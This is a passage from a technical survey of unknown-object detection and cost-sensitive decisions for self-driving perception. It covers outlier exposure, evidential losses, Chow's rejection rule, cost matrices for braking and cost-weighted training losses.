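The weaker features that unknown objects tend to produce offer another signal. In a network that Dhamija and colleagues trained only on handwritten digits, the feature vector just before the logits had an average length of 95 for digits and 32 for unknown characters. Their second loss, called objectosphere, enlarges this difference. It adds a penalty to the entropic loss, where ‖F‖ is the length of the feature vector:

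for a known object: λ · max(ξ − ‖F‖, 0)²

for a negative: λ · ‖F‖²

The constant ξ is the minimum feature-vector length for known objects, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the final layer has no constant terms, a feature vector of zero makes every logit zero and every probability 1/K. Dhamija and colleagues prove that only this zero vector minimizes the loss for a negative example. In the digit experiment, the average length was 77 for known characters and 2 for unknown ones.

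The length of the feature vector can separate the distant shape from the mattress even when their probabilities are the same. The distant shape belongs to a listed class, so training pushes the length of its vector to at least ξ, while it pushes the length of the mattress's vector towards zero. Dhamija and colleagues suggest multiplying each probability by this length. With the average lengths from the digit experiment, the distant shape would score about 26 and the mattress about 0.7.

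They tested the losses in two settings. In the first, the known classes were the ten digits, the negatives were Latin letters, and the test unknowns were Devanagari characters. In the second, the known classes were those of CIFAR-10, and the negatives came from half of the broad categories in CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The unknowns were images from the other half and, separately, photographs of house numbers. The table gives the share of known images that each network classified correctly when the threshold accepted 1% of the unknowns.

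| Training | Devanagari | Other half of CIFAR-100 | House numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary softmax | 7.8% | 23.4% | 46.0% |
| Extra background class | 75.3% | 34.3% | 48.0% |
| Entropic open-set loss | 95.8% | 35.0% | 42.8% |
| Objectosphere loss | 96.6% | 36.0% | 50.7% |
| Objectosphere, multiplied by length | Not listed | 43.3% | 54.5% |

The entropic and Objectosphere losses nearly solve the handwriting problem but help much less with photographs. On house numbers, which look very different from the CIFAR-100 negatives, the entropic loss did worse than ordinary softmax. Objectosphere did better, but it has two constants to tune.

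### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used almost the same loss. For a softmax classifier, their method adds the entropic term for negatives, which they call outliers, with a weight of 0.5 in the image experiments. Their work differs in its outlier data, a very large and varied set such as 80 Million Tiny Images, which was collected from the web. They briefly fine-tuned a trained network on this data, after removing images that also appeared in the CIFAR datasets, and tested it on other kinds of unknown images.

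The table gives averages over the test sets. Here FPR95 is the share of known images that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the unknowns. The score is always the maximum softmax probability.

| Known classes | FPR95 before | FPR95 after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
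| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 63.5% | 28.2% | 66.5% | 90.6% |

These are large gains for a few extra rounds of training. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the weight so that accuracy on known classes barely changed. They also tried a reject class, which improved with outlier exposure but still performed less well.

The method also works when a classifier gives each class a separate probability and these need not sum to 1. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier of this kind to lower all its outputs on outliers, and AUROC rose from 88.8% to 97.1%. This version would also separate the mattress from the distant shape, because the mattress has a target of 0 for every class, while the best output for a shape equally likely to be any of three classes is still 1/3 for each.

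### Unknowns unlike the training outliers

Outlier exposure can help with unknowns that look very different from the outliers used in training. A house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers became better at flagging emojis and street-sign letters. The known digits may have made this easy, since even before outlier training the classifier wrongly flagged only 6.3% of them with the threshold set to catch 95% of unknowns.

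Variety among the outliers matters more than their number. Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to outliers from 10, 30 and 50 CIFAR-100 classes. The area under the precision-recall curve, which measures detection quality while accounting for how rare the unknowns are, rose from 78.5% to 85.1% and then to 85.3%. Using CIFAR-10's ten classes as outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved on the baseline, but 50,000 images from the varied web collection worked nearly as well as the full collection.

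The outliers also have to be hard enough to distinguish from the known classes. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise, the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting other unknowns. Dhamija and colleagues found that training a digit classifier with letters as negatives helped it reject CIFAR photographs, but training it with CIFAR photographs did not help it reject letters. A network can tell a photograph from a digit using crude features that don't help it tell a letter from a digit.

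For driving, this suggests training on outliers that resemble road users, such as mobility scooters, shopping trolleys and statues, along with many other kinds of object. Lookalikes alone are not enough. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to difficult outliers, detection improved for the hardest unknowns but became slightly worse for noise.

Tests can easily exaggerate how well the benefit generalises. Mohan and colleagues criticise the evaluation of OWL, an earlier lidar system. Its developers trained it on one driving dataset, with some categories labelled as unknown, and tested it on another. Some of the same unknown categories appeared in both datasets, so the test partly measured recognition of familiar objects. Mohan and colleagues argue that the unknown categories used in training and testing should not overlap.

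### Synthetic outliers

A developer who has no suitable outliers can generate them. Images are hard to synthesise well, so the method of Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, generates feature vectors instead:

1. Average the feature vectors of recent training objects in each class, and estimate how the features vary around those averages.
2. Treat each class as a bell-shaped cloud with that centre and spread, and draw 10,000 random points from it.
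3. Keep the least likely point as a synthetic outlier. It lies at the edge of the class.
4. Pass the point through the network's final layer to get logits, and compute their energy.

A small additional network, φ, learns to separate the energies of synthetic outliers from those of real objects. Writing E(v) for the energy of a synthetic outlier and E(x) for that of a real object, the extra loss is

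−ln σ(φ(E(v))) − ln(1 − σ(φ(E(x))))

This is ordinary two-class cross-entropy, and its gradients also change the main network's features.

Du and colleagues trained a detector on BDD-100k, a driving dataset with ten labelled classes, and tested it on photographs from COCO and OpenImages that contained none of those classes. They compared VOS with scores from a detector trained without the extra loss. FPR95 here is the share of unknown objects that the detector accepts as known when it accepts 95% of known ones.

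| Method | FPR95, COCO | FPR95, OpenImages | AUROC, COCO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax | 80.9% | 79.0% | 75.9% |
| Energy | 60.1% | 55.0% | 77.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 57.7% | 60.2% | 84.9% |
| VOS | 44.3% | 35.5% | 86.9% |

Average precision on the known classes stayed at about 31%. VOS is clearly better than the other methods at this threshold, but its lead in AUROC over the Mahalanobis distance is only about as large as the variation between training runs. When Du and colleagues put the synthetic outliers in an extra class instead, FPR95 on COCO rose to 53.0% and average precision fell to 30.1%.

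Du and colleagues also compared sources of outliers using a detector trained on PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday objects. Synthetic outliers gave an AUROC of 88.7%, against 90.2% for real images with outlier exposure and 86.0% for random noise in the feature space. Background positions from the training images gave only 63% to 77%, which Du and colleagues attribute to their close resemblance to the known objects. For instance, a background position may contain part of a car.

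In the BDD-100k comparison, the known objects appear in driving scenes and the unknown ones in everyday photographs, so part of the measured difference may come from image style. Wang and colleagues criticised the same weakness in other tests. VOS also scores only the boxes that the detector outputs, so it can't recover a mattress that the detector has learned to treat as background. And if the network gives a mattress nearly the same features as a car, the mattress's feature vector lies near the centre of the car cloud, where VOS generates no outliers.

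### Evidential losses

Evidential losses take a different approach to the problem of the mattress and the distant shape. The network outputs an amount of evidence for each class, so the total can be low even when the classes are evenly balanced. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replace softmax with a function that turns each logit into evidence eₖ of zero or more, and then compute

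αₖ = eₖ + 1

S = α₁ + α₂ + … + α_K

pₖ = αₖ / S

u = K / S

The values α₁ to α_K define a Dirichlet distribution, which gives the likelihood of each possible set of class probabilities. With no evidence, the distribution is flat and the uncertainty u is 1. The distribution narrows and u approaches 0 as evidence accumulates. The table shows the ideal outputs.

| Object | Evidence | Probabilities | Uncertainty u |
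| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear pedestrian | 60, 0, 0 | 0.97, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Distant shape, evenly split | 20, 20, 20 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Mattress | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |

The loss for an example has three parts. With yₖ equal to 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, the first two are

Σ (yₖ − pₖ)² + Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ) / (S + 1)

The first sum is the squared error, and the second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution. The third term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that penalises evidence for the wrong classes. Its weight grows from 0 to 1 over the first ten training epochs. The method does not need outlier examples for training.

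Sensoy and colleagues trained one network on digits and tested it on letters, and trained another on five CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on the other five. Both networks spread probability more evenly across classes for the unknown images than ordinary softmax and several methods that need more computation did. Accuracy on the five known CIFAR-10 classes was 83%, compared with 76% for ordinary softmax and 84% for the best alternatives.

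However, the loss does not produce the second row of the table. Suppose the annotators' labels for the distant shape split evenly and the third part of the loss has its full weight. With evidence of 20 for each class, the three parts are 0.67, 0.01 and 3.25, for a total of about 3.9. With no evidence, they are 0.67, 0.17 and 0, for a total of about 0.8. Training therefore pushes the evidence for the distant shape close to zero, and its uncertainty ends up near 1, like the mattress's. Sensoy and colleagues wanted the evidence to disappear when the network can't classify an example correctly, but as a result u can't distinguish balanced evidence from missing evidence.

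### What evidential uncertainty measures

Researchers have since developed several evidential losses with different justifications. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, show that many of them are equivalent, and work out what they would learn from unlimited data. For a common group of these losses, which use the logarithm of the class probability and penalise departures from a flat Dirichlet distribution with weight λ, their theorem gives the best output as

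αₖ = 1 + ηₖ / λ

where ηₖ is the true frequency of class k among the labels. The frequencies sum to 1, so the total evidence is 1/λ for every object. With three classes and λ = 0.1, a clear pedestrian gets α values of 11, 1 and 1, and the evenly split shape gets 4.33 for each class. Both have an uncertainty of 3/13, or 0.23. The developer sets this number by choosing λ, and it would be the same after a thousand training images or a million.

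The analysis simplifies the loss of Sensoy and colleagues by penalising all evidence. The original loss does not penalise evidence for the labelled class, so the loss for a clear pedestrian keeps falling as evidence for that class grows. The uncertainty then varies between objects, but mainly according to how often their labels conflict.

According to Shen and colleagues, Bengs and colleagues had already shown that the uncertainty does not disappear even with unlimited data. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) argues that it does not match a reference distribution for what the network could know from its data.

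Persistent uncertainty can be appropriate in a detector of unknown objects, since another million photographs of cars should not reduce a network's uncertainty about a mattress. But the theorem applies only to objects like those in training, and no part of the loss determines how much evidence the network will output for anything else. It could still output plenty of evidence for "car" when shown a mattress with a car's outline.

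Shen and colleagues conclude that evidential methods are best seen as out-of-distribution detectors related to energy scores, and that when these methods work, they do so despite estimating uncertainty poorly. They recommend training several networks on resampled versions of the data and then training one evidential network to imitate the group, which takes more computation. Li and colleagues' objection to ensembles would also apply to this approach.

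### Changing the loss or adding to a finished detector

A trained detector may not need retraining if it already computes useful information about unknown objects. Zhang and colleagues tested this by leaving Deformable DETR unchanged and adding a small classifier that decides whether a box contains any object. Its inputs are the hidden-layer score, the highest class probability, the size of the box and its distance from the edges of the image. Training the classifier took minutes, using about 400 images with both known and unknown objects labelled. The Wasserstein distance between unknown objects and background rose from 0.126 with the class probability to 0.538 with the classifier.

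They report that this detected unknown objects better than four detectors retrained in full for this purpose, without reducing performance on known classes. The comparison does not isolate the effect of retraining, because the small classifier learned from human labels for unknown objects, while several of the retrained detectors used labels they had generated themselves. The advantage may come mostly from a few hundred carefully labelled images. The images were also everyday photographs rather than road scenes.

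In 2025, Mohan and colleagues built several training losses into a lidar system. The system uses an evidential loss for the known classes and adds others for voxels (small blocks of space) that annotators labelled as unknown. One of these is the sum of (αₖ − 1)² over the classes, which is lowest when the network assigns no evidence to any of them. This gives the network a direct target for unknown objects, which the original evidential loss lacks. Another loss falls as the gap in average uncertainty between unknown and known voxels widens.

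The system outperformed earlier open-set lidar methods on KITTI-360 and nuScenes. Those tests compared whole systems, so they don't show that the losses would beat a good score computed from an ordinary lidar network. The approach also requires training data in which annotators have labelled unknown objects.

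## Unequal costs and the choice of action

If a system gives an object ahead a 0.90 probability of being a plastic bag and a 0.10 probability of being a person, "bag" is the better guess. But a car that drove on in every such case would hit a person one time in ten. Decision theory assigns a cost to each outcome and selects the action with the lowest average cost.

### The cost matrix

A cost matrix has a row for each action and a column for each possible true state. The entry C(a, k) is the cost of taking action a when the object belongs to class k. If class k has probability pₖ, then

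expected cost of a = p₁ C(a, 1) + p₂ C(a, 2) + … + p_K C(a, K)

and the system takes the action with the smallest sum. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states this rule for classifiers, where each action is to treat the object as a member of some class. It can be right to act as if a less probable class were true. A bank, for instance, may refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

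Suppose that needless braking costs 1, driving into a person costs 500, and the other two outcomes cost nothing.

| Action | Bag (0.90) | Person (0.10) | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drive on | 0 | 500 | 50 |
| Brake | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

Braking is far cheaper. If the probability of a person is p, driving on costs 500p and braking costs 1 − p, so the car should brake whenever p is above 1/501, or about 0.2%. The general formula for two actions and two states is

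threshold = F / (F + M)

where F is the extra cost of braking when the object is a bag, and M is the extra cost of driving on when it is a person. Only the ratio of F to M affects the decision. A developer therefore doesn't need to put a price on a life, but does have to decide how many needless stops are worth one avoided collision. Here the answer is 500.

### Errors in the matrix itself

Costs are easy to get wrong if the entries in a cost matrix are measured from different baselines. Elkan gives the example of a published dataset of loan applicants, whose matrix assigns a cost of 5 to approving a customer who defaults, 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid, and 0 to the two correct decisions. But the bank has the same money after refusing either customer, so both entries for refusal should be equal. The 1 represents the profit the bank missed by refusing a good customer, and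 the matrix leaves out that profit when the bank approves one.

The braking matrix has the same flaw if the cost of braking is delay and discomfort, because the passengers experience both whether the object is a bag or a person. The "brake" row should then be 1 and 1, which raises the threshold from 1/501 to 1/500. The correction matters more when the costs are closer together. If hitting the object would only scratch the bumper, at a cost of 2, the threshold rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

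A missing column can also make an action useless. Elkan shows that the system never needs to choose an action that costs at least as much as another in every column. Suppose the developers assume that gentle braking always stops the car in time. Hard braking is then worse for the passengers in every column, so the car never brakes hard. Hard braking becomes worthwhile only when the developers add a column for a person who steps out close to the bumper.

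Some costs also vary from case to case. A bank that approves a fraudulent payment loses the amount of that payment, so Elkan lets the cost entry depend on the transaction. If a truck is following a car closely, the cost of needless braking might rise from 1 to 20, which would raise the braking threshold to 20/520, or 3.8%. Uber's system in Tempe suppressed braking for one second because of the cost of false alarms, but it applied the same delay in every emergency.

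### Calibration at very small probabilities

With a threshold of 0.2%, the decision depends on a range of probabilities that ordinary calibration tests barely cover. Suppose a detector outputs a 0.1% probability of "person" for each object in a group where 1% are people. The error is less than one percentage point, but the car drives on at an expected cost of 5, compared with 0.99 for braking.

Published calibration figures do not show whether detectors are accurate enough for this. Penquitt and colleagues retrained the detector RT-DETR on soft labels, and its calibration error was still 2.4%, twelve times the threshold. That figure is an average, though, and the error at predicted probabilities near zero could be much smaller or much larger relative to the threshold.

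Measuring the error directly takes a lot of data. If a detector outputs 0.2% for 1,500 objects and none turns out to be a person, the true rate could still be as high as 0.2% at the usual 95% confidence level. With 10,000 such objects, a developer would expect about 20 people, give or take four or five. Annotators also have to label these objects correctly. Penquitt and colleagues found wrong class labels on about 0.12% of the boxes in Cityscapes. If annotators labelled the same share of bags as people, even a perfectly trained network would output 0.12% for a clear bag, more than half the threshold.

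Common training methods can also move small probabilities across the threshold. With three classes and ε = 0.1, label smoothing sets a target of 3.3% for "person" on every picture of a bag, so a network that fits its targets would make the car brake for every bag. With Autoware's twelve labels, the target would be 0.8%, which is still above the threshold. Raising the temperature has a similar effect, and in a two-class network a temperature of 2 turns a probability of 0.1% into 3.1%. Developers who use these methods to reduce overconfidence also have to check how they change small probabilities.

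Developers often add extra examples of rare classes to the training data, which raises the probabilities that the network gives those classes. Elkan derives a correction that assumes each class looks the same in training as on the road. It multiplies the network's odds for a person by the odds of a person on the road and divides by the odds of a person in the training data. Suppose people make up 10% of the training examples but only 1% of comparable objects on the road. An output of 1% then becomes 0.09%, and the decision changes from braking to driving on. If the developer's estimate of the road frequency is wrong by a factor of three, the corrected probability is wrong by about the same factor.

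A developer can instead choose the threshold by experiment, trying different values on held-out data and keeping the one with the lowest total cost. Elkan recommends this for naive Bayes, a classifier that usually ranks examples correctly but gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1. The same procedure works for a neural network, but the held-out data must include enough people to whom the network gives low scores to tell one threshold from another.

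All of this assumes that the network estimates probabilities and a later step applies the costs. Elkan recommends separating the two steps for the methods he studied. In two image-classification tasks, *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) also found that this worked better than weighting the training loss by cost, which the next section covers.

### Chow's rejection rule

Rejection is another action, so it gets its own row in the matrix. The standard rejection rule comes from C. K. Chow. His *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957), on machines that read printed characters, minimised expected cost using weights set in advance for the consequences of each decision. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rejection rule and the tradeoff between error and rejection rates.

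In the 1970 version every wrong class costs 1, the right class costs 0, and rejection costs a fixed amount d. If the system assigns class k, it is wrong with probability 1 − pₖ, so that is the expected cost. The likeliest class has the lowest expected cost, 1 − max pₖ. Rejection is cheaper when

1 − max pₖ > d, which is the same as max pₖ < 1 − d

If a rejection is a tenth as bad as an error (d = 0.1), the system rejects any object whose top probability is below 0.9. A softmax threshold used to detect unknown objects therefore implies how bad a rejection is relative to an error. With K classes, the top probability is never below 1/K, so the system never rejects anything if d is above 1 − 1/K.

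*Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) gives the rejection rule for unequal costs. The system finds the class with the lowest expected cost and rejects the object if that cost is above d.

Chow's 1970 rule and a cost matrix for driving actions can disagree about a person walking a bicycle. If the network outputs 0.5 for pedestrian and 0.5 for cyclist, Chow's rule with d = 0.1 declines to classify her. But hitting a pedestrian and hitting a cyclist both cost 500, so under the action matrix the car brakes without having to decide which she is. Her class would still affect the forecast of her path, as it did in Tempe, and therefore the estimate of whether she will be in the way.

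The cost of a rejection can be hard to state, especially when it is in different units from the cost of an error, as when rejections cause minutes of delay and errors cause injuries. Franc and colleagues analyse two ways to avoid stating it. A developer can limit the average cost of the accepted decisions and reject as few objects as possible, or limit the share of rejections and minimise the average cost of the accepted decisions. They prove that both lead to the same kind of rule as before, which ranks objects by expected cost and rejects those above a cut-off. The developer still needs the relative costs of the errors to rank the objects.

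*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A driving system could, for example, require more confidence to accept "bag" than to accept "person".

### Rejection in a moving car

In many applications, a rejected case can wait. *Learning with Rejection* gives the examples of ordering more medical tests and passing a caller from an automated phone system to a human. But a car travelling at 20 metres per second keeps approaching the object while its perception system waits.

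The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that handing control to a human doesn't work, because people stop paying attention when a car drives itself and cannot regain the context quickly enough. A Level 4 car, which drives without human help within set limits, must always be able to continue or stop safely by itself.

In practice, rejection therefore means slowing down, and its cost depends on what the object is. In this example, slowing down costs 0.2 if the object is a bag. If it is a person, the cost is 50, because the car may still hit them, though less often and at a lower speed.

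| Action | Bag | Person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drive on | 0 | 500 |
| Slow down | 0.2 | 50 |
| Brake | 1 | 0 |

The car should now drive on if the probability of a person is below 0.04%, slow down if it is between 0.04% and 1.6%, and brake if it is higher. At 10% it still brakes, since slowing down would have an expected cost of 5.18. With the extra option, the car slows down for some objects it would otherwise have ignored, and it slows down slightly in many cases where it would have stopped needlessly.

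The figure of 50 also depends on a later decision. Slowing gives the sensors time for a closer look, after which the car can brake or speed up again, so the figure has to include the chance that the closer look changes the action in time. That chance is high for a distant shape that will soon be recognisable, but lower for an object that remains unfamiliar at any distance.

### A column for unknown objects

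In the cost matrix, "reject" is a row because it is an action, and "unknown" needs a column because it is a possible state of the world. Chow's rule has the "reject" row but no "unknown" column, because it assumes the listed classes are complete. If a mattress gets a probability of 0.987 for "car", the rule computes an expected cost of 0.013 and accepts the label.

Suppose a network's only classes are bag and person, and it assigns a mattress probabilities of 99.9% and 0.1%. If hitting a person costs 500, braking for a bag costs 1, and the other outcomes cost nothing, driving on has an expected cost of 0.5 and braking 0.999, so the car drives into the mattress. Suppose the network also has a class for unknown objects, with a cost of 50 for hitting one and nothing for braking. If the probabilities are then 97% for bag, 0.1% for person and 2.9% for unknown, driving on has an expected cost of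 0.5 + 1.45 = 1.95 and braking 0.97, so the car brakes.

The 2.9% is hard to obtain, because a detector of unknown objects usually outputs a score rather than a probability. The strongest network in the tests by Li and colleagues, set to accept 95% of known images, flagged 55% of the unknown objects that resembled known ones. If one object in 1,000 on the road is unknown and the detector performs equally well there, only about 1.1% of the objects it flags are unknown. If the rest are harmless, a flag alone justifies braking only when hitting an unknown object costs at least about 90 times as much as a needless stop.

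### What an unknown object costs

The expected-cost rule uses the average cost of hitting the objects that end up in the unknown column. Suppose that of every 100 such objects, 90 are harmless, nine are debris, and one is a wheelchair user, for whom some driving label sets have no specific class. If hitting debris costs 20 and hitting a wheelchair user costs 500, the average is (9 × 20 + 500) / 100 = 6.8, and the car should brake when the probability of an unknown object exceeds 12.8%. The wheelchair user accounts for 5 of the 6.8. With two wheelchair users and 89 harmless objects in every 100, the average would be 11.8.

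The average therefore depends most on the rarest and most serious cases, for which developers have the least data. It also poorly describes each object in the column, so the car is too cautious about cardboard and not nearly cautious enough about a person.

A developer could instead assign every unknown object the cost of hitting a person. The threshold then falls to 0.2%, and the car stops for leaves and steam. This is defensible at walking speed in a car park, where a needless stop does little harm. On a motorway, the same stop could cause a rear-end collision, so the cost assigned to braking would also have to rise.

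Splitting the "unknown" column by physical properties is more promising. Sensors can often measure an object's height, width and motion without identifying it, and these measurements indicate the cost better than the label "unknown" does. A flat, still object that fits under the car could have a different cost from a tall, moving one. Waymo's software uses a damage score for objects, which the section on recalls covers. Physical measurements have limits, since a cardboard box and a concrete block can have the same shape, and a child is smaller than many harmless objects.

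### The Google Photos error

In 2015 a software engineer, Jacky Alciné, complained that Google Photos had labelled him and a friend, both Black, as gorillas. A New York Times account in the AI Incident Database notes that the term is especially offensive because it echoes centuries of racist tropes.

Russell uses the case to distinguish two roles for a classifier. In a perceptual role, it reports probabilities, such as 70% for a Norfolk terrier and 30% for a Norwich terrier, and another part of the system decides what to do. In a decision-making role, it posts a label, which is an action with consequences. Russell thinks Google almost certainly trained its classifier with an equal cost for every error, so that mistaking a person for a gorilla counted the same as mistaking one terrier for the other.

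If both mistakes are equally bad, the system labels a photograph "gorilla" when it scores 0.6 for "gorilla" and 0.4 for "person". If calling a person a gorilla is 1,000 times as bad as the reverse, the system should use the "gorilla" label only when its probability is above 99.9%.

A correct cost matrix would have prevented the error only if the network had been unsure. Russell acknowledges that it is unclear exactly how the error occurred. If the network gave "gorilla" a probability of 0.9999, perhaps because it had learned from too few photographs of Black people, the matrix would still have produced that label, and the fault would lie in the probabilities.

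Google responded by no longer using the label. Russell reports that by early 2018 the app would not identify a clear picture of a gorilla with two babies. The New York Times tested it again in 2023 with 44 images. PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) reports that searches for cats and kangaroos worked, but searches for gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans and monkeys found nothing. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 587* records that Apple's app also avoided primate labels, while Amazon's applied labels too broadly. These results may be out of date, because Google has since changed how search works, and Marzan's *6 new things you can do with AI in Google Photos* (2025) announced a wider release of its AI search tool.

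Removing a label has the same effect as giving its use an unlimited cost. A photo app without the label "gorilla" can't apply it to even the clearest picture of one. That is acceptable in a photo app, but a driving system can't stop recognising people because it sometimes recognises them wrongly.

### Uncertainty about the costs

Russell proposes instead that the system treat the costs as unknown. He points out that thousands of labels produce millions of possible confusions, too many for Google to have assigned costs to in advance. His talk *Provably Beneficial AI* outlines a system that starts with a structured probability distribution over possible cost matrices. It labels the examples that are safe under that distribution, answers "don't know" for others and asks people for more information. It might ask the designer, for example, whether it is worse to classify a dog as a cat or a person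 as an animal. The proposal is one case of his argument in *If We Succeed* (2022) that AI systems should be uncertain about their objectives instead of optimising a fixed one.

Expected cost is linear in the costs, so for a single decision, a system that is unsure of a cost should act as if it knew the average, provided that the cost doesn't depend on the true class in some way the matrix leaves out. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't make the system more careful. Suppose it assigns probability 0.9 to a cost of 1 for calling a person a gorilla, and probability 0.1 to a cost of 1,000. The average is 100.9, so if the reverse error has a cost of 1, the system should apply the label "gorilla" only when the probability that it is correct is above about 99%. The system is this cautious only because somebody included a small chance of a large cost in the distribution.

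Uncertainty about the cost of an error gives the system a reason to ask. Suppose a photograph has a 5% chance of showing a person, and answering "don't know" has a cost of 1. Using the label has an expected cost of about 5, so the system should decline. If it could first learn the true cost of an error, it would use the label in the low-cost case (probability 0.9), at an expected cost of 0.05, and decline in the high-cost case (probability 0.1), at a cost of 1. The average is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.145, so a question is worth asking if its cost is less than 1 − 0.145 = 0.855. The question is more valuable because the answer also applies to later photographs with the same possible confusion.

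The distribution needs structure because 1,000 labels produce about a million pairs, too many for people to assess individually. If developers sort the labels into ten groups, such as people, animals and vehicles, they need only about 100 costs for confusions within and between groups. But this grouping would assign the same cost to labeling a person a gorilla as to labeling a person a kitten. The first error is worse because of the history of racism, and a system that learned only about people and animals in general would have no basis for asking about it. The cost also depends on who is in the photograph, so one number per pair of labels is not enough.

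A theoretical paper, *The relation of bias with risk in empirically constrained inferences* (2025), analyses a classifier whose losses are measured with some uncertainty. The paper chooses the distribution of possible values by maximising entropy, so that it assumes as little as possible beyond the observations. Maximising entropy can spread uncertainty fairly over the harms that developers have listed, but it doesn't add any they left out.

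For a car, developers have to ask these questions before the drive. They can search recorded scenes for cases where plausible cost matrices recommend different actions, and ask people only about those. For the object with a 10% chance of being a person, braking is right whenever hitting a person costs more than nine times as much as a needless stop, so there's no need to settle whether the ratio is 500 or 5,000. At a probability of 0.1%, the threshold rises to 999, and those two ratios lead to different decisions.

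It also matters who is asked about the relative costs of errors. In Russell's example, the system asks Google's designers, but the label harmed Alciné. In driving, passengers feel every needless stop, while much of the risk of not stopping falls on people outside the car, so the two groups could reasonably give different ratios.

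## Building costs into the training loss

In the previous section, the system used costs after training, when it chose between driving on and braking. A developer can instead include them in the loss, so that the network learns to avoid high-cost errors. This is common practice, but it changes what the network's outputs mean, and in several experiments it worked worse than ordinary training followed by a correction.

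### A weight for each true class

Class-weighted cross-entropy multiplies the loss for each example by a weight that depends on its labelled class k:

loss = −wₖ ln(pₖ)

If missing a person is 99 times as bad as braking for a plastic bag, "person" gets a weight of 99 and "bag" a weight of 1. Let qₖ be the true probability of class k, given what the sensors recorded. The average loss is then

−(w₁q₁ ln(p₁) + w₂q₂ ln(p₂) + … + w_K q_K ln(p_K))

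Dividing this by the sum of all the wₖqₖ, which does not depend on the network, gives an ordinary cross-entropy whose targets add up to one. Ordinary cross-entropy is lowest when the outputs equal the targets, so the best output is

pₖ = wₖqₖ / (w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + w_K q_K)

With two classes, this multiplies the odds of a person by 99.

| True probability of a person | Best output with weights of 99 and 1 |
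| --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.090 |
| 0.01 | 0.500 |
| 0.10 | 0.917 |
| 0.50 | 0.990 |
| 0.90 | 0.999 |

A system that picks the class with the higher output will now choose "person" whenever the true probability is above 1%. This is the right decision, because the expected-cost rule gives the same threshold for these costs. But the output is no longer a calibrated probability, since it is 0.917 when the true probability is 0.10. If the planner treats the output as calibrated and applies its own cost matrix with the same ratio, it counts the costs twice and brakes whenever the true probability exceeds about 0.01%.

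A developer can undo the weighting by dividing each output by its weight and rescaling the results to sum to one. For outputs of 0.917 and 0.083, this gives 0.10 and 0.90 again. This assumes that training reached the best output, which it may not.

### A cost for each pair of classes

A class weight treats every error on a pedestrian alike. Mistaking her for a cyclist adds as much to the loss as mistaking her for a bag, although the car would brake for a cyclist. Autor and colleagues give a loss that can tell these errors apart. Let u(j, k) be the reward for assigning class j to an object of class k. The loss for an object of class k is

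loss = −(u(1, k) ln(p₁) + u(2, k) ln(p₂) + … + u(K, k) ln(p_K))

This is cross-entropy with a soft label made of rewards. The best output for each class is its expected reward divided by the sum of the expected rewards for all classes. Developers can also fill the table with costs, but then the label with the highest expected cost gets the highest output, so the system has to pick the label with the lowest output.

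The difference matters for a person walking a bicycle, because the evidence for a human is split between two classes. Suppose she is so far away that the classifier assigns probabilities of 0.006 to pedestrian, 0.006 to cyclist and 0.988 to bag. The class weights are 100, 100 and 1, respectively. The pairwise rewards for correct labels have the same values, and there is also a reward of 90 for labeling a pedestrian as a cyclist or the reverse.

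| Class | True probability | Output with class weights | Output with pairwise rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian | 0.006 | 0.274 | 0.349 |
| Cyclist | 0.006 | 0.274 | 0.349 |
| Bag | 0.988 | 0.452 | 0.302 |

With class weights, the system chooses "bag", because neither human class beats it alone. With pairwise rewards it chooses one of the human classes. (Adding the two human outputs together before comparing them with "bag" would also work here.)

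An older shortcut sums the costs of all the errors on a class and uses the total as that class's weight. Autor and colleagues show that this training objective differs from the pairwise loss because it discards information about which wrong label the network favoured.

They also prove that developers can recover the true probabilities from the best outputs if the reward table, treated as a matrix, has an inverse, as the table above does. If the reward for confusing a pedestrian with a cyclist were 100 instead of 90, the two classes would be interchangeable, and developers could not recover how the probability divides between them. The planner might be able to brake without that information, but the prediction module would need it to forecast her path.

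### Corrections for rare classes

Developers also use the same weighted loss to compensate for classes with few examples. They often set each class's weight to the inverse of its share of the training data. If cars make up 50% of the labelled objects and wheelchair users 0.1%, the weights are 2 and 1,000. The outputs that minimize the loss are then those that would be best if every class were equally common.

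The ratio of 500 comes from counting labels and has no connection with harm. A trailer class with as few examples would get the same weight as wheelchair users. A developer who wants to account for costs as well as a difference between the training data and the road can multiply the two corrections:

weight = cost × (frequency on the road / frequency in training)

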